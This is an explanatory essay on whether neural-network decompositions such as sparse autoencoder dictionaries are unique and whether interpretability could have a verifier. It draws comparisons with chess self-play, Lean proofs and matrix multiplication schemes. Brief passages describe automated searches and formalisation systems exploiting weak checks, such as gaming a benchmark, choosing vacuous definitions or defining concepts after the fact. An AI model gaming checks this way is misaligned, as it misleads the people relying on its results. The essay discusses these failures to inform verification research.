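# Non-uniqueness of neural network decompositions and whether interpretability can have a verifier

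## What does it mean to decompose a neural network, and what would it take to check the result?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the millions or billions of unlabeled numerical weights that determine what the network computes. Researchers therefore try to break the network into parts small enough to understand one at a time. A decomposition describes a network, or its internal activity, as a set of simpler parts that together reproduce it.

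Several decompositions of the same network can do this about equally well, and researchers have no agreed test for telling a right one from a wrong one. Whether a network has only one right decomposition is easily confused with whether anyone could build a reliable test for decompositions, but answering one question need not settle the other.

### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and later layers compute with that list. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. A neuron is one entry in the activation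 vector inside the MLP.

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Although neurons look like the natural parts to study, a researcher who knows that a polysemantic neuron is active learns very little from that about what the network is doing.

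The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network in superposition represents more properties than it has neurons. Each property has its own direction, a particular weighted combination of neurons. There are more directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and activity along one direction shows up faintly along others. The scheme works only if few properties are present at once, so that this interference stays small.

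Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties (A, B, C and D), each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely options, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss even though the model has no superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that rotating perpendicular directions also makes neurons polysemantic, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Polysemantic neurons are thus a good reason to stop treating neurons as the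 parts of a network, but they only weakly support any particular replacement.

The usual replacement is the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on it. Most methods look for directions, although the survey lists evidence that some representations are not linear. The survey also cautions that even if a researcher finds a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may still represent refusal in other ways, across other layers, that nobody has found.

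### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. The list is its dictionary, and the number of directions on it is the dictionary size. The aim is an approximation of the form

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers, each $d_i$ is a direction, each $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction present (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary size $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. There are then more unknown amounts than numbers to match, and many different combinations could produce the same vector. The extra demand that nearly all the amounts be zero is what gives the problem a chance of a definite answer.

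An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the amounts from the activation vector, and the decoder adds up the directions in those amounts:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. One learned unit, with its direction and its amount, is a latent. Researchers call a latent a feature when they take it to stand for a property that the network represents. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

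$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the experimenter will accept for fewer active latents. The penalty sums the latents' activations instead of counting the active latents because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, which would give gradient descent (training by many small corrections) no slope to follow.

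Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They chose the method over stronger algorithms partly because a stronger one might recover structure that the network itself can't access. The loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful, so they had to check that afterwards. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent in their 4,096-direction dictionary is active. When they set that latent to zero, the network predicted Arabic characters less well. This effect is stronger evidence than the activation pattern, because the SAE isn't trained on the network's outputs.

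Before any of this starts, the experimenter chooses a seed, a dictionary size, and how many latents are active at a time. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights, and runs that differ only in the seed can return substantially different dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 directions on the same layer. The experimenter controls the number of active latents either indirectly through $\lambda$ or with an explicit limit.

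Then there is the architecture. The penalty in the loss above pushes down the amounts of latents that really are present, and Barez and colleagues describe several designs that avoid this:

- Gated SAEs separate the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and leave amounts above it alone.
- Top-k SAEs keep the $k$ largest values and discard the rest, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.
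- Batch Top-k SAEs apply the limit across a batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

No variant is best in every setting, according to the survey. And the network under study does not dictate any of these choices.

### Circuits

Features describe what a network represents at some point in its computation. A circuit is a part of the computation that reproduces a chosen behaviour by itself. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are components (attention heads, MLP layers) or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. One line of work picks a behaviour, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name, and looks for a minimal set of components that preserves the network's performance on a set of such sentences. Another traces how features combine to produce the output on a single prompt. When the nodes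 are SAE latents, the circuit depends on every choice made in building the SAE.

### Canonical units and harmless differences

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "canonical units" for a hypothetical set of features that is unique, complete (no needed feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). Many researchers had hoped to find such a set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described recovering "the network's features" from sparse combinations of directions, as though there were a definite set to recover. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries cover about the same ground less specifically. If so,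 dictionary size would matter less than it seems to, because a small dictionary would summarise a large one.

They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues later argued from experiments that SAEs do not find canonical units. By 2026, Barez and colleagues were advising researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

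Some differences between dictionaries do not count against uniqueness. The order of the latents is arbitrary, since a sum is the same in any order. The length of each direction is also arbitrary, since doubling a direction $d_i$ and halving its amount $f_i$ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) writes the general case as replacing $(d_i, f_i)$ with $(\sigma_i d_i,\ f_i/\sigma_i)$, where each latent has its own positive factor $\sigma_i$.

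This rescaling doesn't change the reconstruction error, but it does change the sparsity penalty. An SAE could therefore cut its penalty almost to nothing by shrinking all the amounts and lengthening all the directions, while keeping just as many latents active. Experimenters usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one. Another remedy is to penalise long directions as well as large amounts. Each latent then has a best scaling, at which the penalty depends only on the product of the two sizes, which rescaling cannot change.

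Researchers therefore ask for uniqueness only up to reordering and rescaling, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) does. This is called identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes like these.

Leask and colleagues give an example of a difference that matters. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and reconstructs a blue square from "blue" and "square". A larger SAE learns nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and reconstructs the blue square from its "blue square" latent alone. Both can reconstruct every input perfectly, but reordering or rescaling one set of latents cannot produce the other.

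The loss is lower for the nine-latent dictionary of compounds, even though the network in this example is stipulated to represent colour and shape. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and every direction in both dictionaries has length one, a blue square containing one unit of each property adds 2 to the sum of amounts in the six-latent dictionary, but only √2, about 1.41, in the nine-latent one.

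### What a verifier would have to do

A verifier is a procedure that reliably accepts or rejects a proposed answer with less work than it would take to find one. Each check must take little computation, because a search may produce thousands of candidates. The verifier must be sound, which means that it accepts no wrong answer. It must also test the property of interest rather than a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in its place. The rules of a game and a mechanical proof checker can meet these requirements within their own domains.

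High cost is the least serious problem a test can have. One response to the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that automation will reach tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than tasks that are hard to check for other reasons. That seems right, because more money and faster machines can make an expensive test practical but can't fix a test that accepts wrong answers.

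Whether a check is sound depends on the claim being checked. Measuring reconstruction error is a sound way to check that a dictionary rebuilds activations to within 5%, but it is hardly a check on whether the dictionary lists the properties the network uses. Bricken and colleagues wanted a decomposition that lets a person say when each feature is active, describe how it affects later computation, and account for a large share of what the layer does. The loss they trained on, however, measures reconstruction and sparsity.

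They looked for a single metric that would track what they wanted and reported finding none that was satisfactory. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together, did not generally correlate with interpretability or sparsity, and runs with hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones. They relied instead on reading through the features by hand, how often latents were active, reconstruction loss, and toy models. Of these, only the toy models allow a check against a correct answer, because their true features were known in advance.

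Non-uniqueness makes this worse. If two decompositions make incompatible claims about a network's parts and both pass every test, at least one is wrong, so passing doesn't show that either is right. This is true even if only one of them has been found, and repeating the same tests with more data or more care may not help.

The argument assumes that the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries conflict, which they do if each is meant to list the network's basic parts. If each is meant only to summarise the activations accurately, both are correct, and the test is right to accept both, just as a proof checker is right to accept two different proofs of one theorem. The argument also requires the dictionaries to tie on every test, which is a strong condition because a new test can break a tie on the existing ones. For example, if the training data contains no blue circles, the SAE that learns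 only compounds will have no latent for them and will reconstruct them badly, while the SAE with separate colour and shape latents will still be able to reconstruct them.

Automated research makes checking more important, because a program that searches for explanations needs a signal to guide it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei expects AI to be much more capable at verifiable tasks because they are much easier to solve. Such searches already exist in interpretability. In *Pando* (2026), a research agent guided by a benchmark score spent about 25.5 hours and some 600 dollars on 78 variants of an interpretability agent. This kind of search finds whatever scores well, including any wrong answers the test accepts.

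Agreement with human experts is an imperfect substitute for a verifier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system's explanations with those of experts on six circuit-analysis tasks from the literature, and the system looked competitive. Closer inspection showed that the experts' explanations could be subjective or incomplete, and that a language model could match them by remembering or guessing the published result.

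## What exactly is unique about a won game or a valid proof?

Automated search has done well in games and in formal mathematics, where a problem often has many correct answers but a unique test for them. A problem has a unique answer if only one candidate is correct, and a unique test if one fixed rule decides every candidate, so that everyone who applies the rule reaches the same verdict. Chess players can win in countless ways, and many theorems have several quite different proofs, but fixed rules settle whether a position is checkmate or whether a step in a proof follows from the steps before it. The lack of a unique answer therefore does not by itself set interpretability apart from these fields.

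### The result of a game as a training signal

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without using human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules and a neural network with random starting weights. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, $p$, and a number, $v$, that predicts how the game will end. Before each move, the program simulates games from the current position, favouring moves that it has seldom tried and that the network rates highly. This search produces new move probabilities, $\pi$, which the program uses to choose moves for both sides.

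When the game ends, the rules give the final position a score $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ pulls the network's prediction $v$ towards the actual result $z$. The term with $\pi$ pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. Only $z$ comes from outside the program. The program's own estimates improve because $v$ is trained to match $z$ and the search relies on $v$.

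In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Training on one fixed signal also produced a varied repertoire, as AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most common human openings and played them often during training.

The score of a finished game is exact, but it doesn't identify the moves that decided the game. If the program blunders and wins anyway, the position after the blunder still gets a score of +1, and only many more games can correct that. A win also doesn't show that the winner played perfectly. Silver and colleagues mention the belief that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, but a match result can't confirm it.

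### Lean and AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a statement and a proof in it, and a program checks that every step follows. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, trains itself to prove statements in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaProof learns from whether Lean accepts a proof, as AlphaZero learned from the results of chess games.

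AlphaProof works in Lean because nobody has an equally reliable check for proofs in ordinary language. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes this difficulty for language models that reason in informal text. It is a press summary of the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). On the problems of the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, with full marks on every problem it solved. Human contestants often earn a few points for a partial argument, but a proof checker doesn't award partial credit.

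Every game of chess starts from the same position, but in mathematics somebody has to choose each statement that Lean checks and write it down correctly.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

One problem in mathematics is close enough to interpretability to be worth working through, because it asks for a decomposition. To multiply two 2×2 matrices in the usual way, one computes each entry of the result as a sum of two products, for example $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. Four entries take eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

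$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & \qquad c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & c_{21} &= m_2+m_4\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6\\
m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}
$$

Anyone can check an entry by hand:

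$$c_{12} = m_3 + m_5 = a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

The two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel and leave the right answer. The entry $c_{11}$ takes longer to write out, since its four products expand to twelve terms, of which ten cancel. The method saves one multiplication in eight, and because the entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, the saving repeats at every level. The work for $n \times n$ matrices therefore grows roughly as $n^{2.81}$ instead of $n^3$.

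Each product in the scheme is a simple part. It consists of a combination $u$ of entries of the left matrix, a combination $v$ of entries of the right matrix, and a list $w$ of the output entries to which the product contributes. Seven such parts add up to the whole operation, which mathematicians write as

$$T = \sum_{l=1}^{7} u^{(l)} \otimes v^{(l)} \otimes w^{(l)}$$

where $T$ stands for 2×2 matrix multiplication and $\otimes$ combines the three lists of coefficients into one part. An SAE also writes its target as a sum of simple parts, although its sum is only approximate.

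A scheme that satisfies the Brent equations is correct for all matrices, not just for a sample. There is one equation for every combination of a left entry, a right entry and an output entry. It requires the product of the two input entries to appear in that output entry exactly once if it belongs there and not at all otherwise. For 3×3 matrices and 23 products, this gives 729 equations in 621 coefficients, which a computer can check almost instantly. Finding a scheme is much harder. The search in *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (Heule, Kauers and Seidl, 2019) took about 35 years of computation time.

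Some schemes differ only trivially. One can reorder the products, or double one factor of a product and halve another, and these are the same harmless changes that researchers allow for dictionaries. Matrix multiplication also has symmetries of its own. For any invertible matrices $P$, $Q$ and $R$,

$$(PAQ^{-1})(QBR^{-1}) = P(AB)R^{-1}$$

so a scheme can be applied to the transformed matrices and the result transformed back. This can turn a scheme with coefficients of 0, 1 and −1 into one full of fractions. Mathematicians count the two as equivalent, and Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices is equivalent to Strassen's.

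That uniqueness depends on which changes count as harmless. If only reordering and rescaling counted, there would be infinitely many seven-product schemes. Mathematicians can justify a longer list of harmless changes because it reflects the symmetries of matrix multiplication. A trained network's activations have no obvious symmetry of this kind, and replacing each direction in a dictionary with a mixture of several would usually mean proposing different features.

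For 3×3 matrices, even the generous list leaves many schemes. The usual method takes 27 multiplications, and in 1976 Julian Laderman found one that takes 23. Ten years later, Johnson and McLoughlin found an infinite family of 23-product schemes with three free parameters. Heule and colleagues added more than 13,000 inequivalent schemes and families with up to 17 free parameters. Perminov (2026) published 62,029 schemes in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, which brought the count to at least 78,634 when combined with earlier collections.

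Perminov used the ranks of the coefficient matrices in each product to show that his schemes are not equivalent. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Two schemes with different lists of ranks can't be equivalent, but two with the same list may or may not be. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, note that algorithms exist to decide equivalence exactly, but that running them against every known scheme takes a lot of computation. They make the comparison easier by defining a normal form, which is a single representative of each family of equivalent schemes. Mathematicians can therefore determine both whether a scheme is correct and whether it is equivalent to another.

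One source of this variety is a simple move. If two products in a scheme share a left factor, say $XY_1$ and $XY_2$, one can replace $XY_1$ with $X(Y_1+Y_2)$ and then subtract $XY_2$ wherever the new product appears. The output and the number of products stay the same, but the parts are different. Perminov calls this move a flip and used long random sequences of flips to find some of his schemes. No two products in Strassen's scheme share a factor, so it allows no flips.

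The same kind of exact check works for 2×2 matrices, which have one answer up to symmetry, and for 3×3 matrices, which have tens of thousands. So having many correct answers does not by itself rule out a verifier. It can even be useful, because some schemes need fewer additions than others. Laderman's scheme needs 98 additions as he wrote it and 62 after later simplification, while people have got other 23-product schemes down to 55. The Brent equations only check whether a scheme is correct, but counting additions is another exact test, and it can rank the schemes.

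An answer can also be unique without being easy to verify. The smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply 3×3 matrices, if the coefficients may be fractions, is 21, 22 or 23, and nobody knows which. Someone who found a 22-product scheme could quickly prove that 22 is enough, but checking one scheme cannot show that no smaller one exists. For integer coefficients, the minimum is known to be 23. A recent proof showed that 23 products are necessary in arithmetic modulo 2, and any integer scheme with fewer would still work after replacing each coefficient with its remainder modulo 2. The same limit applies to interpretability, where researchers often want the smallest circuit or the sparsest dictionary, because checking that a description is accurate does not show that it is minimal.

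The Brent equations cannot be used to identify which scheme a device is running. Suppose an engineer has a chip that multiplies 3×3 matrices using 23 multiplications and wants to know which scheme it runs. All 78,634 schemes satisfy the equations, and every correct scheme gives the same output, so she would have to measure the products inside the chip. Her question has one right answer (apart from trivial differences), but the equations are an exact test only of whether a scheme is correct. Researchers who ask what parts a network uses are in much the same position, except that they have no finite list of candidates and no agreed definition of a part.

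### What these checks leave out

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. One faithful version in Lean states that if the set is not empty, it contains a point $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in the set. Without the assumption that the set is not empty, the statement is false, because an empty set contains no such $x$. Another version states that for each $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$, which is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$ itself.

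Lean would reject any proof of the false version, but it would accept a one-line proof of the trivial one. Both versions look plausible, and the paper reports that current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three as valid output. Engineers who verify software have long had the same problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel had to revise the formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they wanted.

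A bad definition can do the same damage as a bad statement. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system that translates proofs into Lean. The system must not choose definitions that make the goal vacuously true or that already contain the conclusion. A human reader has to catch these failures, which the instructions describe as the most common in this kind of translation.

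OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 shows the value and limits of a check when results arrive in bulk. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model had produced from roughly 4,000 problems. In August, OpenAI had released only ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof.

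A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A wrong sign would stop a Lean proof from going through if the proof contained the same step. But neither Infobae nor Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports whether any of the three had a Lean proof, so the episode is not a clean comparison of results with and without formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the ones without formal proofs.

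Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Lean could in principle check all 30, but it has no test for relevance.

OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, raised a different problem. When the company announced it in September, Scientific American reported that its certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That holds for the proof written in Lean, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that the two don't match. For example, the Lean code proves only a weaker version of one of the paper's estimates. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is right.

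Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, both might be valid, but checking one would not check the other.

This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether it is. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses the term "proof faithfulness" for whether a formal proof reaches its conclusion in the same way as the written argument, and observes that the field has no precise, checkable definition of it. The paper's method splits a written proof into segments and formalises them one by one, so far in Euclidean geometry. An explanation of a network is also a claim about how it reaches its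 outputs, and mathematics is only slightly ahead of interpretability in checking claims of that kind.

Similarly, AlphaZero's game results show that it plays well, but not what concepts it uses, if any. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

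This is good evidence that a strong player can learn something from the positions, though four players are a small sample. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses those concepts, because a concept can help people play better even if AlphaZero doesn't use it. The researchers had an exact verifier for chess but still needed a separate experiment on people to assess the concepts.

### Is a feature more like a theorem or a definition?

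A proof checker accepts or rejects theorems, but it accepts any well-formed definition. How far the comparison with mathematics holds therefore depends on whether a proposed feature is more like a theorem or a definition.

Mathematicians have reasons for preferring one definition to another. They define a prime as a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. If they counted 1 as a prime too, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way would need an exception. Lean would accept either definition and check proofs that use it. The usual definition is better because it makes the theorems simpler, and that is a judgement about mathematics as a whole.

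The colours and shapes in the example from Leask and colleagues look like a choice of this sort. One dictionary has "blue" and "square", and the other has "blue square". Neither vocabulary is false, and anything a researcher says in one can be said in the other, since "blue" means "blue square, blue circle or blue triangle". The researcher also chose between them before training began, by picking the dictionary size. On this view, SAEs returning different dictionaries is no more surprising than two textbooks defining their terms differently. A verifier would then have no grounds for accepting or rejecting features, and could only check statements that use them.

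But a mathematical definition doesn't have to fit any particular object, whereas a feature is supposed to belong to a particular trained network. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on it, and a proposed feature can fail either requirement. For example, when Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script latent to zero, the network could have gone on predicting Arabic just as well, which would have counted against a causal effect. One of the two vocabularies for coloured shapes can also fit the network better than the other. If a later layer responds to colour and ignores shape, "blue" names something that the layer uses directly, and "blue square" does not. As with the engineer's chip, this is a fact about the mechanism, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

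Claims about single features are more like theorems, while whole dictionaries are more like definitions. "Setting this latent to zero makes the network worse at predicting Arabic" is true or false, and an experiment can test it, though the result is evidence from a sample rather than a proof, as it would be in Lean. "This dictionary lists the network's parts" is true or false only once someone has precisely defined "part". The idea of canonical units was an attempt at such a definition, but it requires features to be atomic, which still needs a rule for when one feature counts as a combination of others.

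So a verifier for interpretability would need people to fix the definitions first, as Lean does. Checking could then become mechanical, given a precise definition of a part or a precise claim about behaviour, such as a limit on how often a network makes a certain error. People would still have to judge whether the definition was a good one. Mathematicians judge definitions partly by how much they shorten and simplify everything else. Bricken and colleagues tried a similar idea, a measure of total information, but it did not generally track interpretability.

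The definitions also need to be fixed before the search for explanations begins. A program that can choose the definitions while it searches can always succeed, because it can take any latent and define a concept as "whatever activates this latent". The claim that the latent detects the concept would then be true by definition, and no checker could reject it.

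## Do two training runs find the same features?

Two training runs find only some of the same features. When researchers train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the seed, some latents appear in both dictionaries with nearly the same direction, and others have no close counterpart. Published estimates of the overlap range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers built the SAEs and how they decided that two latents were the same.

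### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the best-known test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment between two lists. They measured how alike two directions are by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With $d_i$ for the directions of one SAE and $d'_j$ for those of the other, the algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ that maximises

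$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\left(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

The directions $d_i$ come from the decoder. Each latent also has an encoder direction, its row of $W^{\text{enc}}$, which determines which activations switch it on. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, which is far closer than two random directions in a space of this size would be, but far from identical.

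The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this rule. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in all, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run were not shared with any of the other eight. That percentage fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

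Many of the unmatched latents look like good features. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored the explanation from 0 to 1 by how well it predicted which texts would activate the latent. The average score was 0.72, and explanations of shared latents scored higher on average. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short strings of characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the Supreme Court latent.

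Paulo and Belrose do not report the losses of the individual runs, so their experiment does not show that the disagreeing dictionaries were equally good. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. If one of those optima had a clearly lower loss than the rest, a researcher could pick that one.

Better evidence of a tie comes from DINOv2, a network that processes images. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on one of its layers with different seeds. The SAEs each left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained and used 552 to 554 latents on an average image patch, so neither reconstruction error nor sparsity gives a reason to prefer one of them. Yet when Li sampled latents and matched them across seeds, four in five pairs had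 a similarity below 0.7 on the encoder side, the decoder side or both.

### Why 30% and 75% do not contradict each other

A year and a half after Paulo and Belrose, a larger study reported much more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They took one run as the anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If latent $i$ has a match in $X_i$ runs, its reappearance rate is

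$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Roughly half the latents were stable and roughly a tenth were unstable. The mean rate of reappearance was about 0.75.

An average over 95 runs measures the same thing as the overlap of two, because adding up the matches latent by latent gives the same total as adding them up run by run. A mean rate of 0.75 therefore means that, on average, a run contains matches for 75% of the anchor's latents. The difference between 75% and 30% must come from the matching rule or from the SAEs.

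The rules differ in two ways. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same one, whereas the Hungarian algorithm uses each latent only once, but on their SAEs both procedures matched nearly the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues also ignored the encoder, which can change the result a lot. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied both a loose and a strict rule to them. About 48% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% passed the strict rule, which also requires the encoder to match.

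The SAEs also differ greatly. The 30% comes from a dictionary eight times as large, on the MLP of a far bigger model. Neither paper reports results for its own SAEs under the other's rule, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap. A percentage of shared features means little without knowing the rule, the dictionary size and the model.

### What raises and lowers the overlap

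Paulo and Belrose found that two runs overlap less when the dictionary is larger or more latents can be active at a time, and overlap more with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports less overlap with larger dictionaries. Two runs matched on 91.8% of latents with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many latents active at a time.

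The trend with size does not hold in every case. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia 160M but fell from 22% to 9% at an early layer of GPT-2. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share dropped early and then levelled off at about 8%.

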